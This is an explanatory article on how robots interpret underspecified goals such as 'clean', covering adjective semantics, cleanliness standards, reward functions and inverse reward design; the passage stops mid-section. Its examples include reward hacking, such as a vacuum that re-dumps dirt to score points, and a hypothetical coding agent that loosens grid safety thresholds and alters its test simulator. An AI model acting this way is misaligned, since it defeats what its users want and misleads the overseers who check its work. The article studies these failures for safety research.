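# How a robot can revise its interpretation of a goal, such as "clean"

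## What "clean" can mean, and how a robot is given a goal

A robot that takes instructions from people has to work out what they mean. The words alone are rarely enough, because speakers leave out whatever they expect a sensible listener to fill in, and a robot may lack the knowledge to do so. Researchers in robotics, planning and AI safety have all worked on this problem, and linguists worked on parts of it before them. Researchers in all of these fields often use housework as an example.

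The instruction "clean the table" means different things in different situations. After breakfast, it means carrying off the plates, putting the milk back in the fridge and wiping up the crumbs, and a damp cloth is enough. After someone has cut raw chicken on it, the table can look spotless and still carry bacteria, so the robot needs a disinfectant and must not use the same cloth on the worktop afterwards. If a half-finished jigsaw covers one end, the robot has to leave several hundred loose pieces of cardboard exactly where they are, even though it could easily class them as litter. If the table is an operating table being prepared for surgery, one touch from an ungloved hand after cleaning contaminates it again.

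The wording is the same each time, but what kind of dirt counts, how much of it may stay, which objects are off limits and when the job is over all depend on the *circumstances*. These are the facts of place, person, time and use that affect what a goal requires. An instruction like this is *underspecified*, meaning it fits several interpretations that call for different behaviour. An *interpretation* is the robot's working account of which outcomes would satisfy the person.

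### An adjective with an endpoint

Some of the difficulty lies in the word "clean" itself. Most adjectives of degree, such as "tall", have no natural endpoint. A man is tall compared with some group of people, and the choice of group sets the cut-off. "Clean" does have an endpoint, which is no dirt at all. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, call such adjectives absolute. On their account, a thing is clean if it has the maximum degree of cleanliness, and dirty if it has any dirt on it.

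If "clean" literally meant free of all dirt, nearly all everyday uses of the word would be false, since no kitchen table is that clean. Kennedy and McNally answer that people talk loosely. Someone who says the theatre is empty tonight need not take it back on spotting three people in the back row, because the statement is close enough to the truth to be useful in that situation. They compare this to measuring with rulers of different precision. A line of 11¾ inches can count as reaching the end of a ruler marked in half inches but fall short on one marked in sixteenths. People would then judge a kitchen and an operating theatre on the same scale of cleanliness, but read it more finely for the operating theatre.

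Rotstein and Winter (2004), in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, think this puts the cut-off in the wrong place. The sentence "Both towels are clean but the red towel is cleaner than the blue one" sounds fine to them, but if "clean" named the very top of the scale, no clean thing could be cleaner than another. In their theory, a thing counts as clean when its dirt does not exceed a zero point that can change with context. They borrow the linguist Alan Cruse's example of a knife that is clean enough for the kitchen but not for an operation. They also describe a glass with a few small spots, which is certainly not clean but not so dirty that one would refuse to drink from it.

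They also report an observation from the linguist Yoon that affects when a robot should stop cleaning. The answer to "Are the toys dirty?" is yes if some of them are, but the answer to "Are the toys clean?" is yes only if all of them are. If a robot has washed nineteen of the twenty dirty toys in a nursery, a parent would therefore still call the toys dirty, not 95% clean.

Whether "clean" has a fixed cut-off is still disputed, and Sassoon and Toledo (2011), in *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes*, set out the evidence on each side. English speakers accept "tall for a ten-year-old" but balk at "clean for a kitchen knife", which suggests a fixed standard. However, a smudge that nobody would mention on a child's shirt makes a tuxedo dirty, which suggests that the standard varies. They propose that people compare a shirt with the same shirt in cleaner or dirtier states,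 and that context determines which states are relevant. Siu, in *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, adds that "Mary believes the towels are clean" can mean clean by the speaker's standard or by Mary's. Even a sincere report that the table is clean therefore leaves open whose standard it has met, and standards differ between and within households.

Whether the slack is part of the word's meaning or enters when people use it matters less to someone building a robot than to a linguist. In either case, the dictionary definition doesn't specify how much dirt is acceptable, and a robot with only the literal endpoint of no dirt at all would never stop wiping.

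### Standards on paper

Hospitals and factories need to specify in writing how clean is clean enough. For a bed pan or a patient's wash bowl, NHS England's *Appendix 2* (2025) requires that all parts be free of blood, bodily substances, dust, dirt, debris and spillages, in all six of its risk categories. Under NHS England's *National Standards of Healthcare Cleanliness 2025*, an auditor passes or fails each item in a room, and the share of passes has to reach 98% in the highest-risk areas but only 75% in the lowest. The definition of a clean object is therefore absolute, while the tolerance applies to how many objects may fail. Kennedy and McNally propose a similar division for the word "clean". Auditors also have some discretion, and should not fail an otherwise clean floor for one or two scuff marks.

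The hospital rules also take circumstances into account. Where a hospital sets the risk category room by room, the category depends on what a room is used for, not what it is called, so an office that clinical staff use will probably need cleaning as often as the ward around it. NHS England wants the cleaning frequency reviewed when a room's use changes. In one of its worked examples, an outpatient area scores 98.1% overall against a target of 87%, but still loses the top rating because its two minor-operations suites, where dirt does the most harm, scored 92.5% and needed 95%.

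Makers of drugs and electronics measure cleanliness by counting particles in the air. Beckman Coulter's *ISO 14644 cleanroom recovery testing explained* lists the limits for each class of cleanroom under the international standard. Class ISO 5 permits 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre, while ISO 8, which also counts as a cleanroom, permits 3,520,000, a thousand times as many. The European Commission (2008) used the lower limit for its strictest grade of work area in rules for making sterile medicines, which it has since revised. The count covers only one kind of cleanliness. ANSI's *Clean Rooms* notes that this standard can't be used to establish the chemical nature of the particles or whether they are alive, and a separate standard deals with microbes.

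### Three forms of goal

A *goal specification* is whatever the robot receives as its goal. It is usually an instruction, a formal condition or a reward function, and each is incomplete in a different way.

Of the ways to give a robot a goal, instructions take the least effort from the person. In *HandMeThat*, a test of how well robots follow ambiguous requests, Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum (2023) name two reasons why people leave instructions underspecified. Speakers assume that the robot already knows what they are trying to do, and they balance accuracy against the effort of saying more. Neither is a fault, since it would be exhausting to list every exception, as in "Clean the table, but leave the jigsaw, the vase, the varnish and the table itself."

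A formal condition is a statement that a computer can check. Wan and colleagues take theirs from BEHAVIOR-100, a set of 100 simulated household activities annotated by hand. The simulator keeps a list of facts about each object, such as dusty(box) or on(apple, table), and each is either true or false. A goal is a logical formula over those facts, and the robot has succeeded when the formula is true. For the breakfast table, the formula might be "not dusty(table)", and for the table with the jigsaw, it would also include "on(piece, table)" for every piece. Formal conditions are attractive because they make success unambiguous. But since dusty(table) has only two values, somebody has already decided how much dust makes a table dusty, and bacteria don't affect the result unless the list of facts has an entry for them.

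A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes, so that the robot can prefer a better one to a worse one even when neither is perfect. Most of the work on learning what people want uses a weighted sum:

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a *feature*, a measurable aspect of the situation, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature matters and whether more of it raises or lowers the score. Suppose φ₁ is the share of visible dirt removed from the table, with a weight of 10, and φ₂ is the number of jigsaw pieces moved, with a weight of −0.5. Clearing the whole table removes all the dirt but moves 40 pieces, for a score of 10 − 20 = −10. Wiping around the puzzle removes 70% of the dirt and moves no pieces, for a score of 7, so the robot chooses to wipe around it.

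Suppose the designer forgets about jigsaws, which amounts to giving φ₂ a weight of zero. Clearing the table now scores 10 and wiping around the puzzle still scores 7, so the robot throws the puzzle in the bin. Any penalty above 0.075 per piece would have saved the jigsaw, so in this example including the feature matters far more than choosing its exact weight. Researchers call the function the designer wrote down the *proxy reward*. The robot does not know the *true reward*, the function that would capture what the person wants. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020) starts from the premise that the two will differ, because people care about more aspects of the world than anyone could list for a machine.

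### Goal, interpretation and plan

A robot can change its behaviour during a job for different reasons that may look the same to an observer. Suppose it is wiping the table, stops, and goes to the cupboard under the sink. If its owner has told it to do the floor instead, the goal specification has changed. If the cloth has fallen apart and the robot needs another for the same job, only the plan has changed. If it has noticed a chicken wrapper in the bin and concluded that the table needs disinfectant, its interpretation has changed, because the instruction is the same but a different outcome now counts as success.

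*HandMeThat* separates the goal, the instruction, its interpretation and the plan by design. In its opening example, a woman takes fruit out of the refrigerator, puts it on the countertop and asks the robot to hand her "that one on the table". She never mentions her goal, which is to bottle the fruit, and her instruction fits several objects. The right interpretation is the knife, since the next step is slicing, and the plan is whatever sequence of moves gets the knife to her. If she had taken a dirty pan to the sink first, the same words would have referred to a different object, though the robot's movements would have been much the same.

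Interpreting was hard for the systems that Wan and colleagues tried. The test contains 10,000 such episodes, in scenes that typically have more than 200 movable objects. Every agent that learned by trial and error or from recorded examples succeeded in fewer than 20% of the episodes held back for testing. The simulator described everything in text, so the robots did not even need to see. These agents predate today's large language models, so the figure is a poor guide to what a robot could manage now. But it does show that an ambiguous request can be hard to interpret even when the robot has a well-defined set of actions and a complete vocabulary of objects.

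A change of interpretation also deserves more scrutiny than the other two changes. The owner knows when she has given a new instruction, and if the robot fetches a new cloth, she still gets the result she expected. But if the robot revises what it takes "clean" to mean, the standard for success changes, and she may not find out until later.

### Reading a preference from a choice

A robot that does not know the true reward can look for evidence of it. In Conn (2016), *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that what people ask for is evidence of what they want, but that it can be wrong. A proxy reward can serve as evidence in the same way. What people do is also evidence, if the robot has some idea of how actions relate to wants. According to Wan and colleagues, this kind of work usually assumes that people act approximately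 optimally for their goals, given what they believe.

The usual way to make "approximately" precise is the *noisily rational model*, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each option's probability is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all options. The number β is how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

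The robot then uses Bayes' rule to revise its belief after seeing the person make a choice. It multiplies the prior probability of each interpretation by the probability of that choice under the interpretation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot thinks "clean" is equally likely to mean free of crumbs or free of germs, and it sees its owner reach for the disinfectant when a dry cloth was also to hand. If she cares about germs, let the disinfectant be worth 2 to her and the cloth 0. If she cares about crumbs, let the disinfectant be worth 0 and the cloth 1, since it is quicker. With β = 1, she would pick the disinfectant 88% of the time if she cared about germs and 27% of the time if she cared about crumbs. Seeing her pick it therefore raises the robot's belief in the germ interpretation from 50% to 77%.

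With β = 3, the same glimpse would bring the robot's confidence to 95%, and with β = 0 the robot would learn nothing from it. The result therefore depends heavily on β, which the robot's designer has to guess or estimate. If the disinfectant was just the nearest bottle, a robot with a high β has become confident because of a coincidence. The model also treats mistakes as random, but people have habits. If an owner sprays everything out of routine every morning, the robot will see the same misleading evidence and become more confident each time.

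### Why one fixed measure fails

Giving the robot one fixed measure of cleanliness to maximise would be simpler, but the robot may find a way to raise its score without making the room cleaner. The standard warning is in Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, where a designer gives a vacuum cleaner one point for each unit of dirt it collects. In a room with ten units of dirt, a machine that does the job properly earns at most ten points. A machine that repeatedly dumps the dirt and collects it again has fifty points after five rounds, though the room is no cleaner than it was after the first. Russell and Norvig advise scoring the result one wants rather than the activity that should produce it, for instance by giving a point for every clean square of floor at every moment. A machine that dumps dirt then misses out on points for as long as the dirt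 lies there.

That repair helps, but the robot still needs some way to tell whether a square is clean. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, discusses this difficulty among other problems, using an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities goes through the cases. A robot told to clean until it can see no mess can satisfy the measure by closing its eyes. If it is rewarded for speed, it may knock over a vase on the way. It may throw out a new phone that it did not recognise, but people don't want a robot that asks them every three minutes what is rubbish. While experimenting with ways to mop, it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and rules of thumb it learned on a factory floor could be dangerous in an office.

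One remedy the paper considers is for the robot to leave things as people would want to find them: chairs under desks, surfaces clear, vases upright. This ideal is still a fixed measure, and Conscious Entities objects that a robot following it would also undo changes people wanted and clear away papers someone left out on purpose. The blog concludes that a robot would need human-level understanding to tell how people want their office in every possible set of circumstances, and that in practice it would be given a smaller, more stereotyped job. The examples don't require that much understanding. To spare the phone, the robot only has to recognise that the object is unfamiliar and leave it alone, which doesn't take a theory of office life.

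Makers of robot vacuums gave their machines a smaller job. Conn writes that the Roomba's designers know the customer wants a clean floor, but the Roomba doesn't, and it just runs a procedure that they expect to work most of the time. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the procedure spreads it through the living room. In August 2016, an owner in Arkansas described in a widely shared Facebook post how his Roomba had run over a puppy's mess in the night and spread it over much of the house. In 2021 the manufacturer, iRobot, released the j7+, a model with a camera and software to recognise solid pet waste and steer around it, and promised to replace machines that failed to avoid it. Other makers now sell vacuums with similar cameras.

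The change affected the machine's features and its route. People at iRobot had learned that covering every inch of carpet sometimes makes it dirtier, and they built that one lesson into the next product. No Roomba already in a home revised its interpretation of a clean floor, and the new model would need another update to handle the next substance that nobody had thought of.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that nobody knows how to build even a simulated robot that cleans houses well. A simple hand-written reward such as "minimise dust" will not produce the right behaviour, there is too little relevant data for a robot to learn by imitating people, and existing methods for learning a reward from human judgements are probably not good enough. He suggests that there will therefore be no highly capable house-cleaning robots until researchers make progress on techniques now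 classed as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their users and designers intend. He finds this inference more natural than the alternative, that the world will fill with powerful and destructive dust-minimisers if better methods come too late.

His premises about data and methods describe research at one moment and could go out of date. The inference is persuasive for failures that a customer can see, because a robot that throws away jigsaws will not sell. It is weaker for the table where somebody cut up the chicken. If the robot wipes away the juices but leaves the bacteria, the table looks clean and the owner has no reason to return the robot.

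## A robot that meets ground its designer never considered

A designer who forgot about jigsaws would find out if her robot swept the pieces of one into the bin during a test. She would then add a penalty for this and test the robot again. If none of her test rooms had a jigsaw, the robot would pass every test, and a customer would discover the mistake.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to reach a target quickly, and she expects it to cross dirt paths and grass lawns. She trains a system to recognise both and writes a reward function that favours short routes and scores dirt above grass. But the place where Rob is deployed also contains lava. The recognition system was not trained on lava, so its output there is meaningless. The reward function turns that output into an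 arbitrary score, and Rob may drive into the lava.

Alice had made no mistake about anything she considered. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving in her test world, so she could not have learned from tests there which of the two to write. The central idea of inverse reward design is that Rob can also work out that both rewards lead to the same driving there. It should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants in the setting she had in mind, not as a definition of what she wants everywhere. Her specification stays the same when Rob reaches the lava, but Rob should become less sure how to interpret it.

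People do something similar when they listen to each other. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. That inference depends on what else the speaker could have said, just as a robot's interpretation of a reward function depends on what else the designer could have written and where she expected the robot to work.

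### From the written reward to the designer's wishes

The method begins with a model of the designer. She has true weights w*, which she cannot write down exactly, and she writes proxy weights w̃ for a training world M̃. A robot that follows w̃ in that world will collect so much dust, cross so much grass and so on. Call the average count of each feature φ̃. (It is an average because the designer expects the robot to plan well but not perfectly, so one reward can lead to several paths.) By her own standards, that behaviour is worth w*·φ̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then apply the noisily rational model to her choice of reward:

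P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

She is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in the training world, and β now measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round, to give the probability of each possible set of true weights w after the robot has seen the reward she wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief about w before it saw the reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every reward the designer could have written, where each reward has its own φ̃.

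Z(w) can provide all of the information, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jigsaw puzzle is on the floor of the training house, each unit of dust is worth 1, and β = 1. The designer can write only two rewards. One sends the robot around the puzzle to collect 2 units of dust, and the other sends it straight through to collect 3 units and wreck the puzzle. She writes the first. The robot has to infer whether her true weight on wrecking the puzzle is 0 or −10.

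The detour leaves the puzzle alone, so exp(w·φ̃) is e², or about 7.4, under either weight, but Z differs. If she doesn't care about the puzzle, the direct route adds e³ to the sum, so Z is 27.5 and she would have chosen the detour only 27% of the time. If she cares a great deal, the direct route adds almost nothing, so Z is 7.4 and she would almost always have chosen the detour. A robot that started with even odds is now 79% confident that she cares.

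If the training house had no puzzle, no reward the designer could write would make the robot wreck one, so Z would be the same under both weights and the odds would not change. By the same reasoning, Rob should not treat Alice's silence about lava as evidence that it is harmless.

Z is hard to compute in any realistic problem because it sums over a vast or infinite set of rewards, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find φ̃ for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first takes a limited sample of rewards, plans with each and adds up the results. The second replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over the paths the robot could take, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established way to infer a reward from demonstrations. The robot plans in the training world with Alice's reward, treats the resulting behaviour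 as if she had demonstrated it β times, and looks for weights that would explain it. It uses a larger β when it assumes she is better at designing rewards.

### Acting on an uncertain reward

The robot now has a range of possible weights and must choose a path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use *risk-averse planning*. The robot draws a sample of weights from its updated beliefs, scores each path using the sampled weights that rate it lowest, and takes the path with the highest of these scores. If it maximised the expected score instead, it would behave exactly as if it were certain of the average weights.

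Suppose a robot trained in a house without chalk drawings starts work in a house where a child has drawn on the floor. Weights of 0 and −10 on erasing a drawing fit the designer's reward equally well. Erasing this one would collect 3 units of dust, and leaving it alone would score 0.

| How the robot decides | Score for erasing | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the reward literally | +3 | Erases |
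| Expected score, 50% chance of the −10 weight | −2 | Leaves it |
| Expected score, 10% chance of the −10 weight | +2 | Erases |
| Worst case, at either chance | −7 | Leaves it |

A robot that plans by expected score will erase the drawing whenever the chance of the −10 weight is below 30%. A worst-case planner will refuse to erase it if the −10 weight appears in its sample, however small the chance of that weight. If the chance is 10%, a worst-case planner that draws only ten weights will miss the −10 weight about a third of the time and erase the drawing.

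The training house had no drawings, so the designer's reward doesn't affect these odds. The odds come entirely from the prior, which somebody had to choose. With inverse reward design, the robot can recognize that it doesn't know how much drawings matter, but it needs another source to estimate how likely they are to matter a lot.

Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome is scored as zero. If erasing the drawing scores zero, leaving it scores −3 under the 0 weight and +7 under the −10 weight. The worst case for leaving it is then −3, so the robot would erase it, even though nothing about the house or the owner has changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compared several reference points, and in their trials the average feature counts from the training world worked best. With that choice, the robot falls back on something like the behaviour its designer has already seen.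 They suspect that this reference point did well because their test worlds resembled the training world, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell and compared the result with that of a robot that took the written reward literally.

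In the side-effects condition, the robot had an indicator for every kind of terrain, including lava, but the lava indicator never came on in training. The literal robot used whatever weight the proxy reward happened to put on lava. The robot with inverse reward design inferred that any weight on lava would have led to the same training behaviour, so it planned for the possibility that lava was bad.

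In another condition, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot could head for the false target, much as the dirt-dumping vacuum scores points without cleaning. The robot with inverse reward design relied on neither sensor alone, because moving the weights from one to the other would have changed nothing in training. It went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

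Those conditions are unrealistically easy, because a designer who forgot lava would be unlikely to build a lava indicator. In the harder tests, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer scored the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and did not consider lava. In one version, she fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers from 1,000 samples of familiar terrain. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to those labels.

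The robot with inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in the conditions with indicators, and it did about as well when the designer had worked from raw numbers. This is the paper's most impressive result, because neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Every method did much worse with the classifier, which had to give lava one of three familiar labels and had a fair chance of calling at least one lava cell a target. The robot's inference also became harder, because it had to use a weighted sum of raw readings to explain behaviour based on labels. A household robot that has to label everything on the floor as rug, toy or rubbish would have the same trouble with a chalk drawing.

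### What the robot has to know already

The method requires the robot to know the setting the designer had in mind. Suppose it wrongly believes that the training house had drawings in it and that the designer was happy to see it erase them. With β = 1, it calculates that she would have written such a reward 95% of the time if she didn't care about drawings and less than 0.1% of the time if her weight on them was −10. Its belief in the −10 weight falls from 50% to about 0.1%, and it confidently wipes the floor. If it instead forgets that the training house had drawings, it is only left with doubts it could have resolved. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments on a related error, where the robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing between. A company could record every room in which it tested a robot, but it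 would be harder to record what the designer was picturing when she wrote the reward.

The robot must also be able to represent the right feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described only by its amounts of red, green and blue. Probably no weighted sum of these three colours would capture what Alice wants, and inference cannot find a reward that is not among the candidates. If a cleaning robot measures only how much loose powder is on the floor, it cannot tell a drawing from a spill of plaster dust, and a person may have to supply the missing feature.

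The model of the designer also relies on the usual assumption that people's mistakes are random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave tests with human designers for later.

Their other main reservation is that risk-averse planning makes a robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. If Rob came across a giant pot of gold, it would steer around it. This matters a lot in a home, where people bring in new things every week, because a cleaning robot that refuses to touch unfamiliar objects will soon avoid most of the furniture.

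One reply is that the robot can make better guesses about unfamiliar things. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that the world an AI system enters already contains information about what people want, because people have been changing it to suit themselves. The chalk drawing, unlike the dust, is something a person spent time on. That is a reason for the robot to consider the −10 weight more likely, though not a conclusive one, since people also make stains.

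The same paper distinguishes ordinary damage from catastrophe, which could make a robot less timid. Marklund and colleagues compare an agent's performance with two reference values. The baseline value is what people would get with no agent at all, and the orthogonal value is what they would get if events were unrelated to their preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase scores below the baseline but far above the orthogonal value. In their grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scored 7.5 would have done harm, while one that scored 1 would have undone most of what people had achieved. A designer could reserve worst-case planning for losses as large as the second and let the robot rely on expected scores when only vases or chalk are at stake.

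### Asking, and writing more than one reward

The robot could also ask the owner before erasing the drawing. It then gains 3 if she doesn't mind and 0 if she does. At even odds, asking averages 1.5, against 0 for leaving the drawing alone. At a 10% chance of the −10 weight, asking averages 2.7, against 2 for erasing without asking. Asking therefore improves the average by 1.5 units of dust in the first case and 0.7 in the second, and the robot should ask if the burden of interrupting her is smaller than that.

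*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) puts the questions to the designer in advance. In the paper's example, Alice is writing a reward for an agent that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. She adjusts the weights on price and stops until the agent correctly picks the $7 nonstop flight, then considers the job done. But she has forgotten about red-eyes, and on its next search the agent buys a cheap one. Inverse reward design alone can't prevent this, because it can learn from her reward only that the $7 flight was the best on the list.

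In active inverse reward design, Alice chooses between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would pick an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 red-eye. She wants neither, but her preference for the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight, which her favourite flight could not have shown. In tests with simulated designers, small questions like this, even when chosen at random, led to better decisions in new settings than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Larger questions, with more reward functions to choose from, did better at first because they quickly identified the best training behaviour, but they helped less afterwards. Questions that the program chose to be informative did better than random ones.

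Alice's list included red-eye flights, but her map had no lava, and Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training world, however many questions it asks. They suggest designing training worlds to include such features, but someone would still have to think of them. A later project, *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, combines the questions with risk-averse planning, so that the robot is careful about anything the questions did not cover.

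Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each setting. A designer who tunes one reward for a kitchen, a nursery and a workshop often finds that fixing the behaviour in one room breaks it in another. With separate rewards, she only has to get each room right, and the robot multiplies the evidence together:

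P(w | all the proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × P(w̃₂ | w, M̃₂) × …

Each reward also comes with its setting attached, so the robot no longer has to guess which one the designer had in mind.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people working on grid maps and 60 working with a simulated robot arm that moved around a person, a vase and a table. On average, participants who wrote separate rewards took 51.4% less time. The resulting plans had 69.8% less regret in new settings, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan. In follow-up studies, separate rewards helped most when each setting contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two features or all five, the approaches performed about equally well. The time saving was clear with five settings but not with three, seven or nine.

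These are the best human data for this family of methods, but they cover only part of the problem. The researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, so the studies measure how well people can turn a known goal into numbers. In practice, a designer also has to decide what the goal is. And the robot still has no evidence about chalk drawings if no setting contains one.

### What the user expects the robot to do

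Alice understood her robot but was wrong about the world. Users at home may misunderstand the robot itself, and *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) argues that any goal they give it will reflect those mistaken beliefs. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cup of tea and explains that the robot should fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take down the good tea leaves and brew them. The user doesn't know that this robot can't climb ladders. Left to itself, the robot would use the nearest leaves, poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, which would satisfy the request but not make the tea the user wanted.

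The robot can't follow the plan, but it can work out where the user thought the plan would lead. It simulates the steps with the abilities the user believes it has, and arrives at an end state in which there is tea, the leaves are good and somebody has used the ladder. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that this end state contains everything the user wants, along with some things that don't matter. If the robot can bring about the whole end state in its own way, it does so without asking. If it can't, it asks about particular items, such as whether the ladder matters. Asking "Is that all you need?" would not work, because people don't mention what they can't imagine being different, such as tea being made with water.

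In the tea example, the robot needed 4.2 questions on average. Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the method on 25 standard planning problems, and in 13 of them it found an acceptable plan without asking anything. It saved few questions in the block-stacking problems, where the end states were small. In one of those, it asked an average of 6.4 of 7 possible questions.

No users took part in these tests. Mechergui and Sreedharan used each problem's original goal as the user's hidden goal, and randomly deleted one condition from it to make the goal they gave the robot. They created each set of false beliefs by deleting parts of the robot's description. They also told the robot everything the user believed. A robot in a home would have to find out what its user believed, and if it guessed wrong, it would simulate the wrong end state and ask about the wrong things.

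### How much a fixed objective would have to contain

A designer might try to avoid all this by writing a much better objective at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result about how much that objective would have to contain. The result concerns objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and an agent capable enough to find the highest-scoring outcome within its reach. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

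For the results to stay above a chosen safety threshold, the objective must carry at least this much information about what the designer wants:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what people would get from an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal. The objective has to identify an acceptable outcome and a long list of alternatives in case that outcome is unattainable. Marklund and colleagues estimate that for the coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

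The bound is not always so large. Suppose, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, that the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, and p is one in a million. The formula then gives about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs. The argument therefore depends on the estimate that acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of another. An extended version lets outcomes share a value within groups, but not across them. Inverse reward design makes nearly the opposite assumption, since the weight Alice puts on grass applies to every lawn. Preferences about housework seem to fit this assumption better. The theorem is more worrying for agents in settings so complex that nobody could list the features that matter.

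Where the theorem does apply, the robot can't get around it through clever inference, because a reward inferred from Alice's message can't contain more information about her wishes than the message did. Marklund and colleagues suggest two possible solutions. One is to limit the agent. They prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with even a tiny amount of information about the designer's wishes can do better than having no useful agent, provided it optimises weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The other is to keep updating the objective through feedback, questions and observation while the agent works. They leave it to future research to determine whether that would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

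Recent papers on learning rewards, including *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), still cite inverse reward design. Weighted sums of features are still common, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), and it is still hard to check whether a reward captures what its designer meant. However, the designer may now be a machine. *RDA* (2026) defines reward design as a task for an automated system, which receives an instruction as text or video and searches for the reward whose resulting behaviour best matches the instruction in a given environment. Alice then doesn't have to choose the weights herself. But if that environment has no lava, the behaviour can match her instruction perfectly whatever weight the reward gives to lava.

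## A kitchen robot that learns when the stove matters

A robot can recognise everything in a room and still misjudge how much one object currently matters. Suppose a robot arm carries dishes across a kitchen. When the stove is off, the arm can pass straight over the burners. When the stove is heating up, the arm should keep some distance so the heat doesn't damage its gripper, and at full heat it should stay further away. The owner's instructions and her concern for safety stay the same throughout.

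Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use this example to argue that circumstances often change how much a feature matters while the person's underlying preference stays the same. (They published the work at a 2026 conference as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*.) A robot that treated a hot stove and a cold stove as separate tasks would need a new reward whenever the temperature changed. A hasty owner and a cautious one may disagree about detours, but both know that a cold stove won't burn anything. If the researchers are right, the robot can learn once how heat affects the importance of distance, then reuse that knowledge for other owners.

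### Reshaping a feature

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues add a step between the features and the usual weighted sum. A *calibrated feature* is a function that takes an ordinary feature, such as distance from the stove, and the state, which is the robot's full list of measurements, including stove heat. It returns a reshaped value of the feature between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the robot that heat affects how much stove distance matters, so it has to learn this too.

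A simple function, much simpler than those in the paper, shows the idea. Let d be the distance from the stove, from 0 (at the stove) to 1 (far away), and let h be the heat, from 0 (off) to 1 (full):

reshaped value = 1 − h(1 − d)

At d = 0.2, the value is 1 when the stove is off, 0.6 at half heat and 0.2 at full heat. Moving out to d = 0.8 raises it by 0.6 at full heat, by 0.3 at half heat and not at all when the stove is off. Suppose this detour carries a time penalty of 0.5, and the owner's weight on the reshaped feature is either 1 or 3.

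| Owner's weight | Stove off | Half heat | Full heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hasty) | Straight across | Straight across | Detour |
| 3 (cautious) | Straight across | Detour | Detour |

The same function works for both owners, and each owner's weight stays the same in every column.

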